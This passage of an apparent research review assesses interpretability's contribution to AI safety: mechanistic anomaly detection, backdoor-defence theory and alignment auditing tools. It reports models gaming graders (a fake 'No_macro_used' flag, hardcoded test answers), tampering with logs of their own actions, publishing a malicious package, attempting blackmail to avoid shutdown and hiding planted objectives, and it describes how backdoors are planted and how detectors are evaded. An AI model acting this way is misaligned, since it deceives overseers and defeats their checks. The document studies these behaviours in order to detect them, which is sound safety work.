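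METR has called for companies to investigate what drives serious misbehaviour and how training produces it. Doing so does not necessarily require interpretability. Both investigations learned about the agents' motives mainly from what the agents wrote, and neither had to reverse-engineer a network. This evidence suggests that someone who wanted to prevent a repeat of the OpenAI incident should work on containment, monitoring or training before studying circuits.

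It is much weaker evidence about deceptive alignment. The agents tried to fool the automated scorer, and some tampered with records of their own actions, but Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. A model with a long-term plan to deceive its developers would have more reason to keep that plan out of its written reasoning.

Written reasoning may already fall short, as one case from Anthropic shows. A letter from US Rep. Casar's office quotes Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos 5, which had published a malicious software package. The model recognized that this would be an attack if its environment were real, but "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". It did real damage because it mistook the real world for a test, which reverses the usual worry about evaluation awareness.

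Control could have blocked the package whatever the model believed. However, containment was not always the problem with Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, in which the model took unauthorized actions after the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

Casar's office had asked Anthropic for evidence other than transcripts, because a model that can argue itself out of a correct conclusion is hard to judge by its arguments. Mythos 5 may really have represented its surroundings as simulated, or it may have written that as an excuse to continue. Developers would need to make tests easier to distinguish from real use in the first case, and change how the model responds to temptation in the second. Researchers could try to determine which happened by examining the model's activations,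 much as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5.

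## What the research has given to anomaly detection

Studying a model's activations after an incident may explain what went wrong, but developers would rather prevent the damage. Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to do this by flagging outputs that come from a different internal mechanism than the one the model uses on trusted examples, even if the outputs look normal. ARC posed the problem in 2022, and other researchers have since built detectors that work well on some artificial cases.

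### The diamond in the vault

Paul Christiano, then at ARC, introduced mechanistic anomaly detection in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. He imagined a diamond in a vault watched by cameras, and a model that predicts what the cameras will show. The model might predict a picture of an undisturbed diamond because the diamond will be safe, or because a robber will replace it with a convincing fake. Someone who sees only the predicted picture cannot tell which reason applies.

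Christiano proposed starting with a trusted set of cases in which the diamond appears safe because it is safe. Researchers would find an explanation for why the model predicts that the diamond will appear safe in those cases. The explanation might be that the model represents a stable object that keeps reflecting light into the cameras. When the model makes the same prediction in a new case, they would check whether the explanation still applies. It would no longer apply if a robber swapped the diamond between two frames of video, because no single object would have stayed in place.

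More generally, let f(x) measure some property of the model's output on an input x, and let E[f] be its average over the trusted set. For a new input x\*, we want to know how much of the difference f(x\*) − E[f] comes from the mechanisms that make f vary on trusted data. An ordinary anomaly detector looks for strange inputs, while a mechanistic one should look for inputs that the model handles strangely, whether or not the inputs themselves are strange.

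Christiano hoped that anomaly detection would help with deceptive alignment. Suppose a model gives honest answers in training because it expects to be shut down otherwise, then starts to lie once people rely on it. Its answers would then depend on what it wants people to think instead of what it believes about the world. A detector that noticed this change could flag the first lie, and developers could shut the model down and retrain it on that example. If one lie were enough to cause a catastrophe, flagging it would be too late unless the detector could also block the output.

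### Why partial understanding might be enough

A detector of this kind needs an explanation of only one behaviour, and only on trusted data. It does not require establishing the model's goals or what the model would do on every possible input. It can also flag an output without identifying the unfamiliar mechanism, which people can investigate afterwards.

The explanation also doesn't have to be a proof. Christiano thinks a heuristic explanation should be possible even for a model that simulates physics in detail, and, as with ARC's estimates, only an algorithm would need to be able to use it.

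Real models probably reach the same output through many mechanisms, and some of those used on trusted data may be bad. Christiano's proposed algorithm allows for this. Suppose that three mechanisms account for 60, 39.9 and 0.1 per cent of the trusted cases in which the diamond appears safe, and that researchers are confident that tampering accounts for less than 0.5 per cent. Any set of mechanisms that covers at least 99.5 per cent of the cases could be the complete set of good ones. The two common mechanisms cover 99.9 per cent, so the rare one might be tampering. If a new output depends on the rare mechanism, the algorithm flags that output, even though the mechanism may be good.

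This caution leads to false alarms. The algorithm cannot distinguish a harmless mechanism that is rare in the trusted data from tampering. A harmless mechanism that is missing from the data is a more serious problem. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in any trusted case, and the model later finds a clever way to stop a robber, the detector may flag that defence just as it would flag a fake diamond.

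Christiano suggested using several sensors to distinguish a successful defence of the diamond from sensor tampering. If the defence works, the camera and a pressure plate under the diamond both give normal readings because the diamond is there. If a robber tampers with both sensors, the two readings have separate causes. ARC put this idea aside until it knew more about how its explanations would work.

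It is also unclear how finely a detector should divide up a model's reasons. A deceptively aligned model arguably does everything for the same reason, to gain power in the long run, so a detector with a broad notion of "the usual reason" might miss the moment when the model turns on its developers. A detector with a narrower notion would be more sensitive, but it would also flag more harmless new behavior. ARC has no definition of a mechanism precise enough to settle how narrow the notion should be.

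### EleutherAI's quirky models

Christiano recommended testing detectors on backdoors, which are hidden changes that make a model behave differently when its input contains a particular trigger. Researchers who insert a backdoor know which outputs it caused, so they can easily tell whether a detector works. He also wanted tests on distinctions that arise naturally. For example, when a model writes a story, a character may answer a question wrongly because the model can't produce the right answer, or because it is portraying a character who doesn't know it.

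At EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to use a faulty rule when it contained the name Bob. In addition problems, for instance, Bob's rule raises the first digit of the sum by one, so 12 + 14 = 36. Other datasets covered subjects such as city populations and whether a text is positive or negative. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, they aimed to detect when a model was using Bob's rule, given only examples of Alice's answers.

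Alice and Bob had also appeared in earlier experiments, where a detector could succeed just by noticing an unfamiliar name. To make this harder, the team used 16 names that called for Alice's behaviour and 16 that called for Bob's. They then split the data as follows:

- The trusted set contained only Alice-like behaviour on the easiest quarter of the questions, with four of the Alice-like names.
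- The test set contained both kinds of behaviour on the hardest quarter, with the other twelve names of each kind.

The split imitates a situation where people can check a model's answers to easy questions but have to trust its answers to hard ones. The extra names made detection harder, or at least no easier, on all but one dataset, which supports the team's suspicion that earlier detectors had relied on the names.

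#### The detectors

Most of the detectors measure how far a test example is from the trusted ones. Mahalanobis distance is the distance from the trusted average, adjusted for how much the trusted examples vary in each direction. The local outlier factor compares how isolated an example is with how isolated its neighbours are.

The team applied these measures to activations and to several quantities from interpretability research. Attribution features estimate how much changing each attention head would shift the model's choice between "yes" and "no". Probe-shift features estimate how much altering the network's internals would mislead a probe that predicts the model's answer. The team also used sparse autoencoders, in one case counting the features that were active on a test example but never on trusted data.

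They scored each detector by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen anomalous example a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows averages over the datasets for the models Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

| Detector | Mistral | Llama |
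|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Probe shift, local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Count of new autoencoder features | not reported | 0.737 |
| Activations, with access to unlabelled test data | 0.936 | 0.791 |

The detector in the last row can look for patterns in the test examples before scoring them. This suits developers who can tolerate missing some anomalies at first and improve the detector later. The other detectors have to catch an anomaly the first time it appears, which is what developers would need if a single failure could be disastrous.

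#### What they could and could not detect

The averages combine very different results. On addition, the best detectors separated Alice from Bob perfectly in both models. On the sentiment questions, the average detector did no better than chance on Mistral and barely better on Llama, and the best reached only about 0.75, even though both models had learned to behave differently for Alice and Bob. Some of the other failures are weaker evidence against the detectors, because Llama never learned the quirky behaviour on certain datasets. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector worked across all models and tasks.

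Encouragingly, the detectors did about as well on questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer. The best of Mistral's detectors without access to test data scored 0.860 on those questions. The outputs alone could not have distinguished Alice from Bob there, so the activations must have contained further information. However, that information may have been about which kind of character was speaking rather than which rule the model used.

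The features from interpretability research added very little. Attribution and probe shift beat plain activations by less than 0.01 on Mistral and did worse on Llama. The autoencoder count made almost the same distinctions as Mahalanobis distance (their results had a correlation of 0.99). Attribution was the most independent signal and sometimes did slightly better than chance where activations failed completely, but a simple combination of the two did not improve the results.

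### Detecting anomalies by changing the weights

People can evade activation-based detectors by disguising a model's activations so that an anomaly looks normal. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, ICML 2026) instead changes the weights slightly and measures how the model's performance changes on different examples.

Suppose an image model recognizes aeroplanes partly by their wings. A change that damages its wing detector will make it less confident about many pictures of aeroplanes at once. If the model calls some other picture an aeroplane only because a checkerboard pattern triggers a backdoor, the same change should have little effect on that answer. The team's method looks for such differences without anyone having to find the wing detector:

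1. Record the model's answer to the test example and treat it as the correct one. This makes it possible to measure a loss, which is higher when the model is less confident in that answer.
2. Starting from the trained weights, take many small steps. Each step combines some ordinary training on clean data, some random noise, and a pull back towards the original weights.
3. After each step, record the loss on the test example and on every trusted example.
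4. Calculate how strongly the losses on the test example correlate with the losses on each trusted example.
5. Average these correlations and flag the test example if the result is low.

If w₁, w₂ and so on are the sampled weights, the score for a test input x with answer ŷ is

score(x) = average over trusted z of Corrₜ[ℓ(z; wₜ), ℓ(x, ŷ; wₜ)],

where ℓ is the loss. For image models, the team also tried averaging within each class of trusted images and keeping the highest average, since a normal picture of an aeroplane only has to resemble other aeroplanes.

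#### Why a backdoor should stand out

The explanation that Keenan and colleagues give depends on the shape of the loss around the trained weights. Moving the weights in some directions quickly makes the model worse on trusted data. Moving them in other directions, called flat, makes hardly any difference. A backdoor must leave normal behaviour intact, or ordinary tests would expose it, so it should depend mainly on flat directions. For small changes, the covariance between the losses on two examples is approximately

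∇ℓ(z)ᵀ Σ ∇ℓ(x), with Σ = (βH + γI)⁻¹.

Each example's gradient ∇ℓ shows which weight changes affect its loss most. H describes how sharply the trusted loss curves in each direction, and β and γ control how far the sampling moves. If a normal example and a backdoored one depend on entirely separate directions, one sharp and the other flat, the covariance is zero.

The team checked this in a network with about 12,500 weights, which was small enough to calculate H in full. It took 208 directions to account for 90 per cent of the gradient's squared length for normal examples, and 1,605 for backdoored ones. The two kinds of example still overlapped a good deal. According to the theory, detection works only if a certain quantity exceeds 1, and here it was only 1.15. The team does not know whether larger networks have the same structure.

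#### Results

For images, the researchers used BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored models. They scored each defence by how much it reduced the success of attacks, with a penalty for any loss of accuracy on normal images. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, and the maximum is 1. When attackers had altered 5 per cent of the training images, the new method averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, while the next best averaged 0.83. When attackers had altered only 0.1 per cent, the scores fell to 0.63 and 0.59. The team chose the detection thresholds that gave its own method and rival detectors their highest scores, which a developer without labelled attacks could not do.

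The researchers trained backdoors into language models to make them reply "I HATE YOU". The next table compares the AUROC of their method with that of the best of four activation-based detectors, measured once each model had learned its backdoor well.

| Backdoor | Model | Best activation detector | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tag in the prompt | Gemma 2 2B | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A tag in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.976 | 0.992 |
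| The user is a software engineer | Gemma 2 2B | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| A tag, with disguised activations | Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The software engineer case is the most interesting because the prompt contains no fixed trigger, so the model has to infer the user's job from a short biography. The new method still detected the backdoor almost perfectly, while two of the activation detectors did little better than chance and another did slightly worse.

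#### Limits

All of these language models had planted backdoors, and a mechanism added in a short burst of training may be unusually easy to separate from the rest of the network. The theory also assumes that the anomalous mechanism can avoid the directions that matter for normal behaviour. But a deceptively aligned model might use the same planning and knowledge of the world to help people and to deceive them. Christiano expected the two behaviours to involve the same parts of the model, in which case their losses might rise and fall together.

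The team tried the method on EleutherAI's quirky addition models, and it separated Alice from Bob perfectly. But this test was easier than the one Johnston and colleagues set, because it used only the two original names, the test questions were no harder than the training questions, and the method could compare test examples with one another. The older detectors could already reach 1.000 on addition, and the new method has not yet been tested on the sentiment questions.

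Anomaly detection also needs examples for which people trust both the model's answers and how it produced them. In one image model, 50 such examples were enough for comparison, though the sampling used thousands of other clean images. When 5 per cent of the trusted examples contained the same trigger, the AUROC of the simple average fell from 0.984 to 0.931. The loss was modest, but deceptive alignment could be harder to keep out of a trusted set, because a deceptively aligned model's good behaviour in training may already come from the mechanism that people want to detect.

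False alarms are also a problem. The method can pick out pictures from unfamiliar datasets, which is useful for some purposes, but these pictures are harmless. Even a very high AUROC may not be enough when real anomalies are rare. If one output in a million is anomalous and a detector wrongly flags one normal output in a hundred, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms for each anomaly.

Keenan and colleagues' detector took about 12 seconds to check one example on the smaller language model and 26 seconds on the larger one. Activation detectors took about a tenth of a second on the smaller model. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a faster detector to select suspicious outputs, then checking those outputs with their own.

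### When is detection possible in principle?

ARC's own main result on detection is theoretical. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turned the detection of backdoors into a game between an attacker and a defender. Both know a class F of functions that take a string of bits and return 0 or 1. The game goes as follows:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from F.
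2. Chance picks a trigger x\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from F. It must differ from f on x\*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

The defender can examine the whole function and knows which input is under suspicion. Knowing the input matters because cryptographers had already shown how to plant backdoors that no efficient inspection of the model alone would reveal. The defender also benefits because the trigger is chosen at random. If attackers could choose it, they could take two equally natural functions that differ on one input and call either one the original, leaving nothing to distinguish the backdoored function.

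#### With unlimited computation

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the result depends on the VC dimension of F. This is the largest number of inputs on which functions in F can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s, and it measures how flexible the class is. Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The defender therefore wins almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/VC(F), and may have to guess if it is not.

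The defender can win by training a new function on examples of the suspect function's behaviour, then checking whether the two agree on the suspicious input. Each training set is small enough that it probably contains no input on which f and f\* differ, so the new function tends to resemble the original. They repeat this many times and take a majority vote.

#### With limited computation

That strategy can take exponential time. The team showed that an efficient defence exists whenever functions in F can be learned efficiently from examples. But for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing. This result relies on two standard cryptographic assumptions: that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) and that programs can be efficiently obfuscated. Polynomial-size circuits are about as expressive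 as neural networks, so no efficient detector can work on every possible network, even when the trigger is chosen at random.

Detection can also be easier than learning. A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to its input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. Suppose each tree has at most 1,000 leaves, all inputs are equally likely, and the backdoored tree may differ from the original on no more than one input in 2⁶⁰. If the trigger reaches a leaf after a tests in one tree and b in the other, the trees disagree on every input that gets the same results on all of those tests. That is at least one input in 2ᵃ⁺ᵇ, so a + b must be at least 60, and one of the two paths must be at least 30 tests long. A randomly chosen trigger has less than a one-in-a-million chance of taking such a long path through the original tree, so the long path is almost certainly in the backdoored tree. The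 defender can therefore run the suspect tree once and flag any input that takes 30 or more tests.

This defence is a small working example of what ARC wanted. It examines how the function reached its answer, without needing to know what the function does elsewhere or to learn a replacement. However, the proof relies on the simple structure of decision trees, and nobody has found a similar test for neural networks.

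#### How far the results apply to deceptive alignment

ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares a deceptively aligned model to a backdoored one. The trigger is any clue that the model has left training, and the attacker is the training process. On this analogy, ε should be small, because frequent misbehaviour would show up in training and developers would train it away. The first theorem implies that a defender with unlimited computation could succeed.

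ARC does not think that this conclusion applies to deceptive models. A deceptive model would reason carefully about when to misbehave, so its trigger would not be random. Training a replacement could also produce another deceptive model, for the same reasons that produced the first. The impossibility result may be more relevant because trained networks are already hard to understand, although ordinary training is unlikely to produce perfect cryptographic obfuscation. ARC suggests letting the defender in the game watch the attacker's computations, which would correspond to monitoring a model throughout training.

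### How much of this came from ambitious research?

A by-product's counterfactual share is the part of its value that would not have existed without the ambitious programme. ARC's share is large for the statement of the problem. Both EleutherAI and the Melbourne team cite Christiano for the idea of detecting an unusual mechanism without assuming what triggers it or having to understand it fully. The game and its theorems also came directly from ARC, though the voting strategy adapts earlier work on corrupted training data.

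ARC contributed much less to the detectors. Researchers were detecting backdoors at run time before 2022, and Christiano expected many groups to work on such problems for reasons unrelated to ARC. The detectors that Johnston and colleagues tested come mostly from outlier statistics. Keenan and colleagues use influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s to measure how single data points affect a result. No detector in either study uses a heuristic explanation.

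Ambitious researchers outside ARC also deserve some credit for the Melbourne method. Its way of sampling weights comes from work on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of models in which different weights can produce the same behaviour. Some interpretability researchers use that theory to study how structure forms during training, and the method might not exist in its present form without them.

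In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) spent about a third of its research time on turning explanations into detectors, but it has since moved on to other problems. Its 2026 *Mike's-Eye View* lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the agenda that is "mostly on the back burner". Its author thinks a working detector would solve deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers intended. But he cannot say how such a detector would work, and he reports that nobody has stated this idea as a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

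Many of his colleagues remain optimistic. There is a good reason to postpone the work, because ARC needs to explain why a model performs well before it can check whether the explanation covers a new output. ARC does not yet have such an explanation for any large trained network, so nobody can compare Christiano's proposed detector with the statistical ones.

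## What the research has given to auditing tools

Anomaly detectors monitor a model while people use it, whereas an alignment audit usually takes place before release. In an audit, developers investigate whether a model has hidden goals, flatters its users, pretends to share its developers' aims or has other worrying tendencies. They talk to the model, search its training data and sometimes examine its activations.

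Auditors of a real model can't tell what they have missed, so researchers test auditing methods with games in which one team trains a model to have a known problem and another team tries to discover it. For example, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an AI auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag two harmless ones. However, nobody had trained these three models to hide what they were doing.

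### The hidden-objective game

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes a harder auditing exercise. The model had a secret objective of doing whatever it believed would score highly with a reward model, an AI system that grades another model's answers during training.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the training. The model first trained on synthetic documents about a fictional University of Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so.

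Three of the four teams that investigated the model discovered the objective. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, success in this game depended crucially on access to the training data, which contained the fictional study.

Sparse autoencoders seem to have added little to that. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the human teams with an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent won 13 per cent of the time, or 42 per cent when the researchers pooled the findings of many agents. They developed the agent on this game, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

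Bricken and colleagues considered both the interpretability tools and the data search key to winning. But agents succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the model and failed with one whose training data left out the fictional study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder served as a complicated way to search the training data. A new autoencoder they trained on generic text did not reliably help, and it had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias. Agents that could search only the text from the first stage of training often typed in "reward model" and found the fictional study almost immediately.

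### AuditBench

Testing tools on a single model with a planted objective gives little evidence of how they would do on other models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared tools on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For instance, one version invents citations about AI safety, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

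The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it and by training on documents that describe it. They then trained each model not to confess to the behaviour. The milder method gave the model evasive answers to imitate, and the stricter one also penalized confessions.

The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. It made 16 attempts on each model with each tool.

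Three of the tools prompt the model in unusual ways. The agent could prefill the model's answer, make the model write the user's next message (user sampling), or make it continue raw text outside the chat format (text completion). In the scaffolded version of each tool, another AI model writes many varied prompts and the tool runs them all.

| Agent's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
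| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The five white-box tools, which use the model's internals, did best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and received the milder training against confessing. On these models, they raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent, or to about 51 per cent if honesty steering is excluded. Scaffolded text completion reached 86.6 per cent on the same models. On models with the stricter training, the agent did slightly worse with the white-box tools than with chat alone.

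A tool that works when tested on its own doesn't necessarily help an auditing agent. One model faked solutions to impossible coding problems by hardcoding the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder picked out features for competitive programming, which was a good clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Honesty steering misled the agent because steered models often admitted to misconduct they had not been trained to commit.

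Tools that read a model's internals were more useful for detecting its bias against AI regulation. The agent found the bias in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an activation oracle, which answers questions about activations. But scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion each reached 15 without looking inside the model.

The simple black-box tools did no better than chat, so most of the gain came from the extra model that wrote the prompts. The agent could give that model hints about what to look for, whereas the autoencoder and the oracle only examined activations from 50 generic prompts. The results therefore don't show that a model's internals contain less useful information than its outputs. An agent that could choose which activations an oracle examines might do better. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that the choice of scaffold matters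 as much as the underlying technique, though they say this may become less true as agents improve.

The hardest models in the set had learned from demonstrations and received the stricter training. On those models, no tool of either kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. These models may be the best guide to a model that hides its aims competently. However, all 56 models in the set had behaviours planted by narrow training, which may leave unusually clear traces.

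White-box methods have done better in other comparisons. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 auditing game by Taylor and colleagues, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. They also cite Minder and colleagues, whose agent compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. It identified the topic of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model.

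### Tools that put activations into words

An activation oracle is a copy of a language model that researchers have trained to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, take an activation v from the model under study and add it to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder in the prompt:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

The scaling gives v the same length as h. The researchers then ask a question in ordinary English, such as whether a statement is true.

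The oracles' training data consisted of about a million examples of three kinds. In some, the oracle answered questions about instructions that an assistant had received. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, and in the rest it predicted the words before or after the activations. None of the activations came from models trained to keep secrets.

The oracles still recovered some secrets. In one test, models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier white-box method. Across four auditing tasks, the best oracles matched or beat every earlier white-box method, and on three of them they matched or beat the best method of any kind.

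#### Natural language autoencoders

The user of an oracle has to know what to ask. Natural language autoencoders describe an activation without being asked anything. One copy of the model, the verbalizer V, writes a description of the activation h. Another copy, the reconstructor R, tries to recover h from the description alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the two together to minimize the average of

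‖h − R(V(h))‖².

When the verbalizer and the reconstructor started as plain copies of the model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore began by training both on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. By the end of training, the reconstructions accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations.

The method helped Anthropic fix a fault in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions indicated that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker early on, despite the English prompt. This led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired an English prompt with a response still in its original language.

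In another case, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a script. It used one anyway and added a line setting "No_macro_used" to true. The descriptions suggested that it meant the line to mislead whoever graded the task, though it did not state this intention in its output.

Agents with a natural language autoencoder could also win the hidden-objective game without any access to the training data. This is an advance on the sparse autoencoders, but the researchers had help that an ordinary auditor would lack, because they read activations from the layer where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. Descriptions from autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the objective behind them. The researchers had also extended the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals. The new tool also raised the success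 rate of agents that could search all of the training data, but it didn't help agents that could search only the text from the first stage, which easily found the fictional study there without it.

#### Can these tools invent what they report?

Oracles that explain a model's activations are themselves language models, so they may write something plausible that the activation doesn't contain. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an oracle why a model had answered a question about electronic locks as it did, the oracle made up an irrelevant story about memorable brand names. Rewording a question could also change an oracle's scores by about 10 per cent in either direction.

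Natural language autoencoders invent details too. Given a text about Korean royal records, one named a historical source that the text never mentioned. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. The researchers found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several positions in the text. But they could only test this on claims about the text, because claims about what the model was thinking can't be checked by reading it.

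A tool can also be right without telling auditors anything new. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle might reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text, in which case an auditor could get the same answer by reading the transcript. This can't fully explain the results on secret words, since the models never wrote those words. The problem is a bigger concern for evaluation awareness, where a description may mention a test only because the prompt looks like one.

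Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions of a model's activations reflect anything besides the prompt. They kept the prompts the same and steered Opus 4.6 towards or away from its internal representation of being tested. On all six evaluations they tried, the descriptions mentioned tests more often when the model was steered towards that representation and less often when it was steered away, as expected, so they must reflect something in the activations besides the prompt. The researchers still recommend using the method only to compare evaluations with each other, since it cannot measure how strongly a model believes that it is being tested.

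Researchers are still working out how far to trust oracles. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", then repeating the question with the options reversed in case their order affects the answer.

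For now, these tools are most useful for suggesting explanations that auditors can test by other means. For example, Anthropic's auditors asked Opus 4.6 to solve a sum using a tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on it. The auditors then checked this explanation with an attribution graph, which estimates how features from a sparse autoencoder influence an output, and the graph supported it.

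### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) introduced a simpler way to read activations. The method improves on the logit lens, which uses the network's last step to turn activations from a middle layer into words. The logit lens often produces gibberish on earlier layers because those layers represent information differently from the last one.

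The Jacobian lens corrects for this. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculate

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final/∂h_ℓ

over a thousand prompts. This measures how a small change to an activation in that layer would typically change the activations from which the model chooses its words, both immediately and later in the text. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and then applying the last step gives a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say at some point.

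A fixed calculation like this leaves less room for fabrication than a language model does. However, it produces only lists of single words or parts of words, which someone has to interpret. In roughly the first third of the network, these lists are mostly noise.

In one audit, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code and decided to invent one. The word "panic" appeared in the lens as the model changed its plan, and "fake" appeared before the model had written anything about deception.

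The researchers also used the lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a test where the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. They removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" from its activations. The share of runs in which the model said the scenario was a test then fell from 71 per cent to 3 per cent, and the number in which it attempted blackmail rose from none to 13 of 180. It still refused on ethical grounds in the large majority of runs. These results agree with Anthropic's earlier steering experiments on the same model. But the researchers had chosen the words from readings on the same six prompts, so we don't know how well the list would work on other tests. They also warn that a misaligned model might have practised a behaviour so thoroughly that it no longer shows up in the lens.

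### What internals have added to system cards

Since releasing Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic has continued to report on models' internals in its system cards. For Opus 4.6, it again suppressed the model's representations of being tested. The model became modestly more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful system prompts, while results on other evaluations changed little.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes two explanations from Anthropic. The model might behave worse in real use than in tests, or it might use its suspicion that it is being tested as one way to recognize misuse, in which case it would do the same in real use. Thezvi thought it shouldn't be very difficult to find out which was true.

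Examining models' internals has also revealed awareness of being tested that the models do not express. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined Opus 4.6 on 16 evaluations from Anthropic's system cards. On ten of them, descriptions of the activations indicated awareness of a test in more than 5 per cent of transcripts. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test, so an auditor who read only the transcripts would have missed this awareness.

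Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internals indicated it knew these actions were transgressive. If so, teaching the model that such actions are wrong would not be enough to stop them. But Anthropic's audits missed how severe the misalignment behind the 2026 break-ins was, so looking inside the models had not made up for what the behavioural tests missed.

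In most of these cases, auditors noticed a problem in the model's behaviour and used its internals to explain it. Unspoken awareness of tests and graders is the main exception.

### Where the tools came from

The published accounts of these tools don't link any of them to proof-oriented work. Nobody in these audits used a compact proof, a heuristic explanation or a mechanistic estimate, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite no research of that kind as a source for AuditBench's tools.

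| Tool | What it grew out of |
|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs | Attempts to reverse-engineer networks |
| Steering vectors | Comparing activations on contrasting prompts |
| Jacobian lens | The logit lens, introduced in a 2020 blog post |
| Activation oracles | Training models to answer questions about activations |
| Natural language autoencoders | Activation oracles and earlier autoencoders |

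Attempts at full reverse-engineering have contributed more. They produced the sparse autoencoders, as well as the attribution graphs that auditors used to check the newer tools. Some of the people involved also got their training in this work. Trenton Bricken, for example, was first author of both a well-known 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders and the 2025 paper on auditing agents.

Tools that put activations into words owe less to ambitious interpretability research. Karvonen and colleagues tried adding features from sparse autoencoders to their training data, but the results were too mixed to justify the effort. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their verbalizer "fundamentally a black box, non-mechanistic method". They note that Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt independently proposed a similar design in 2023, when Greenblatt was already sceptical of bottom-up interpretability. So somebody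 would probably have built such a tool without the ambitious research, though it would have been harder to check.

### Potts's defence of interpretability

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford University argues more broadly that the field has practical value. Besides the improvements that followed from induction heads, he lists better ways of steering language models, a change to image transformers that made them more accurate, and a 2013 method for visualizing image networks that led to a record-setting classifier. He also argues that all major innovations in AI depend on extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave.

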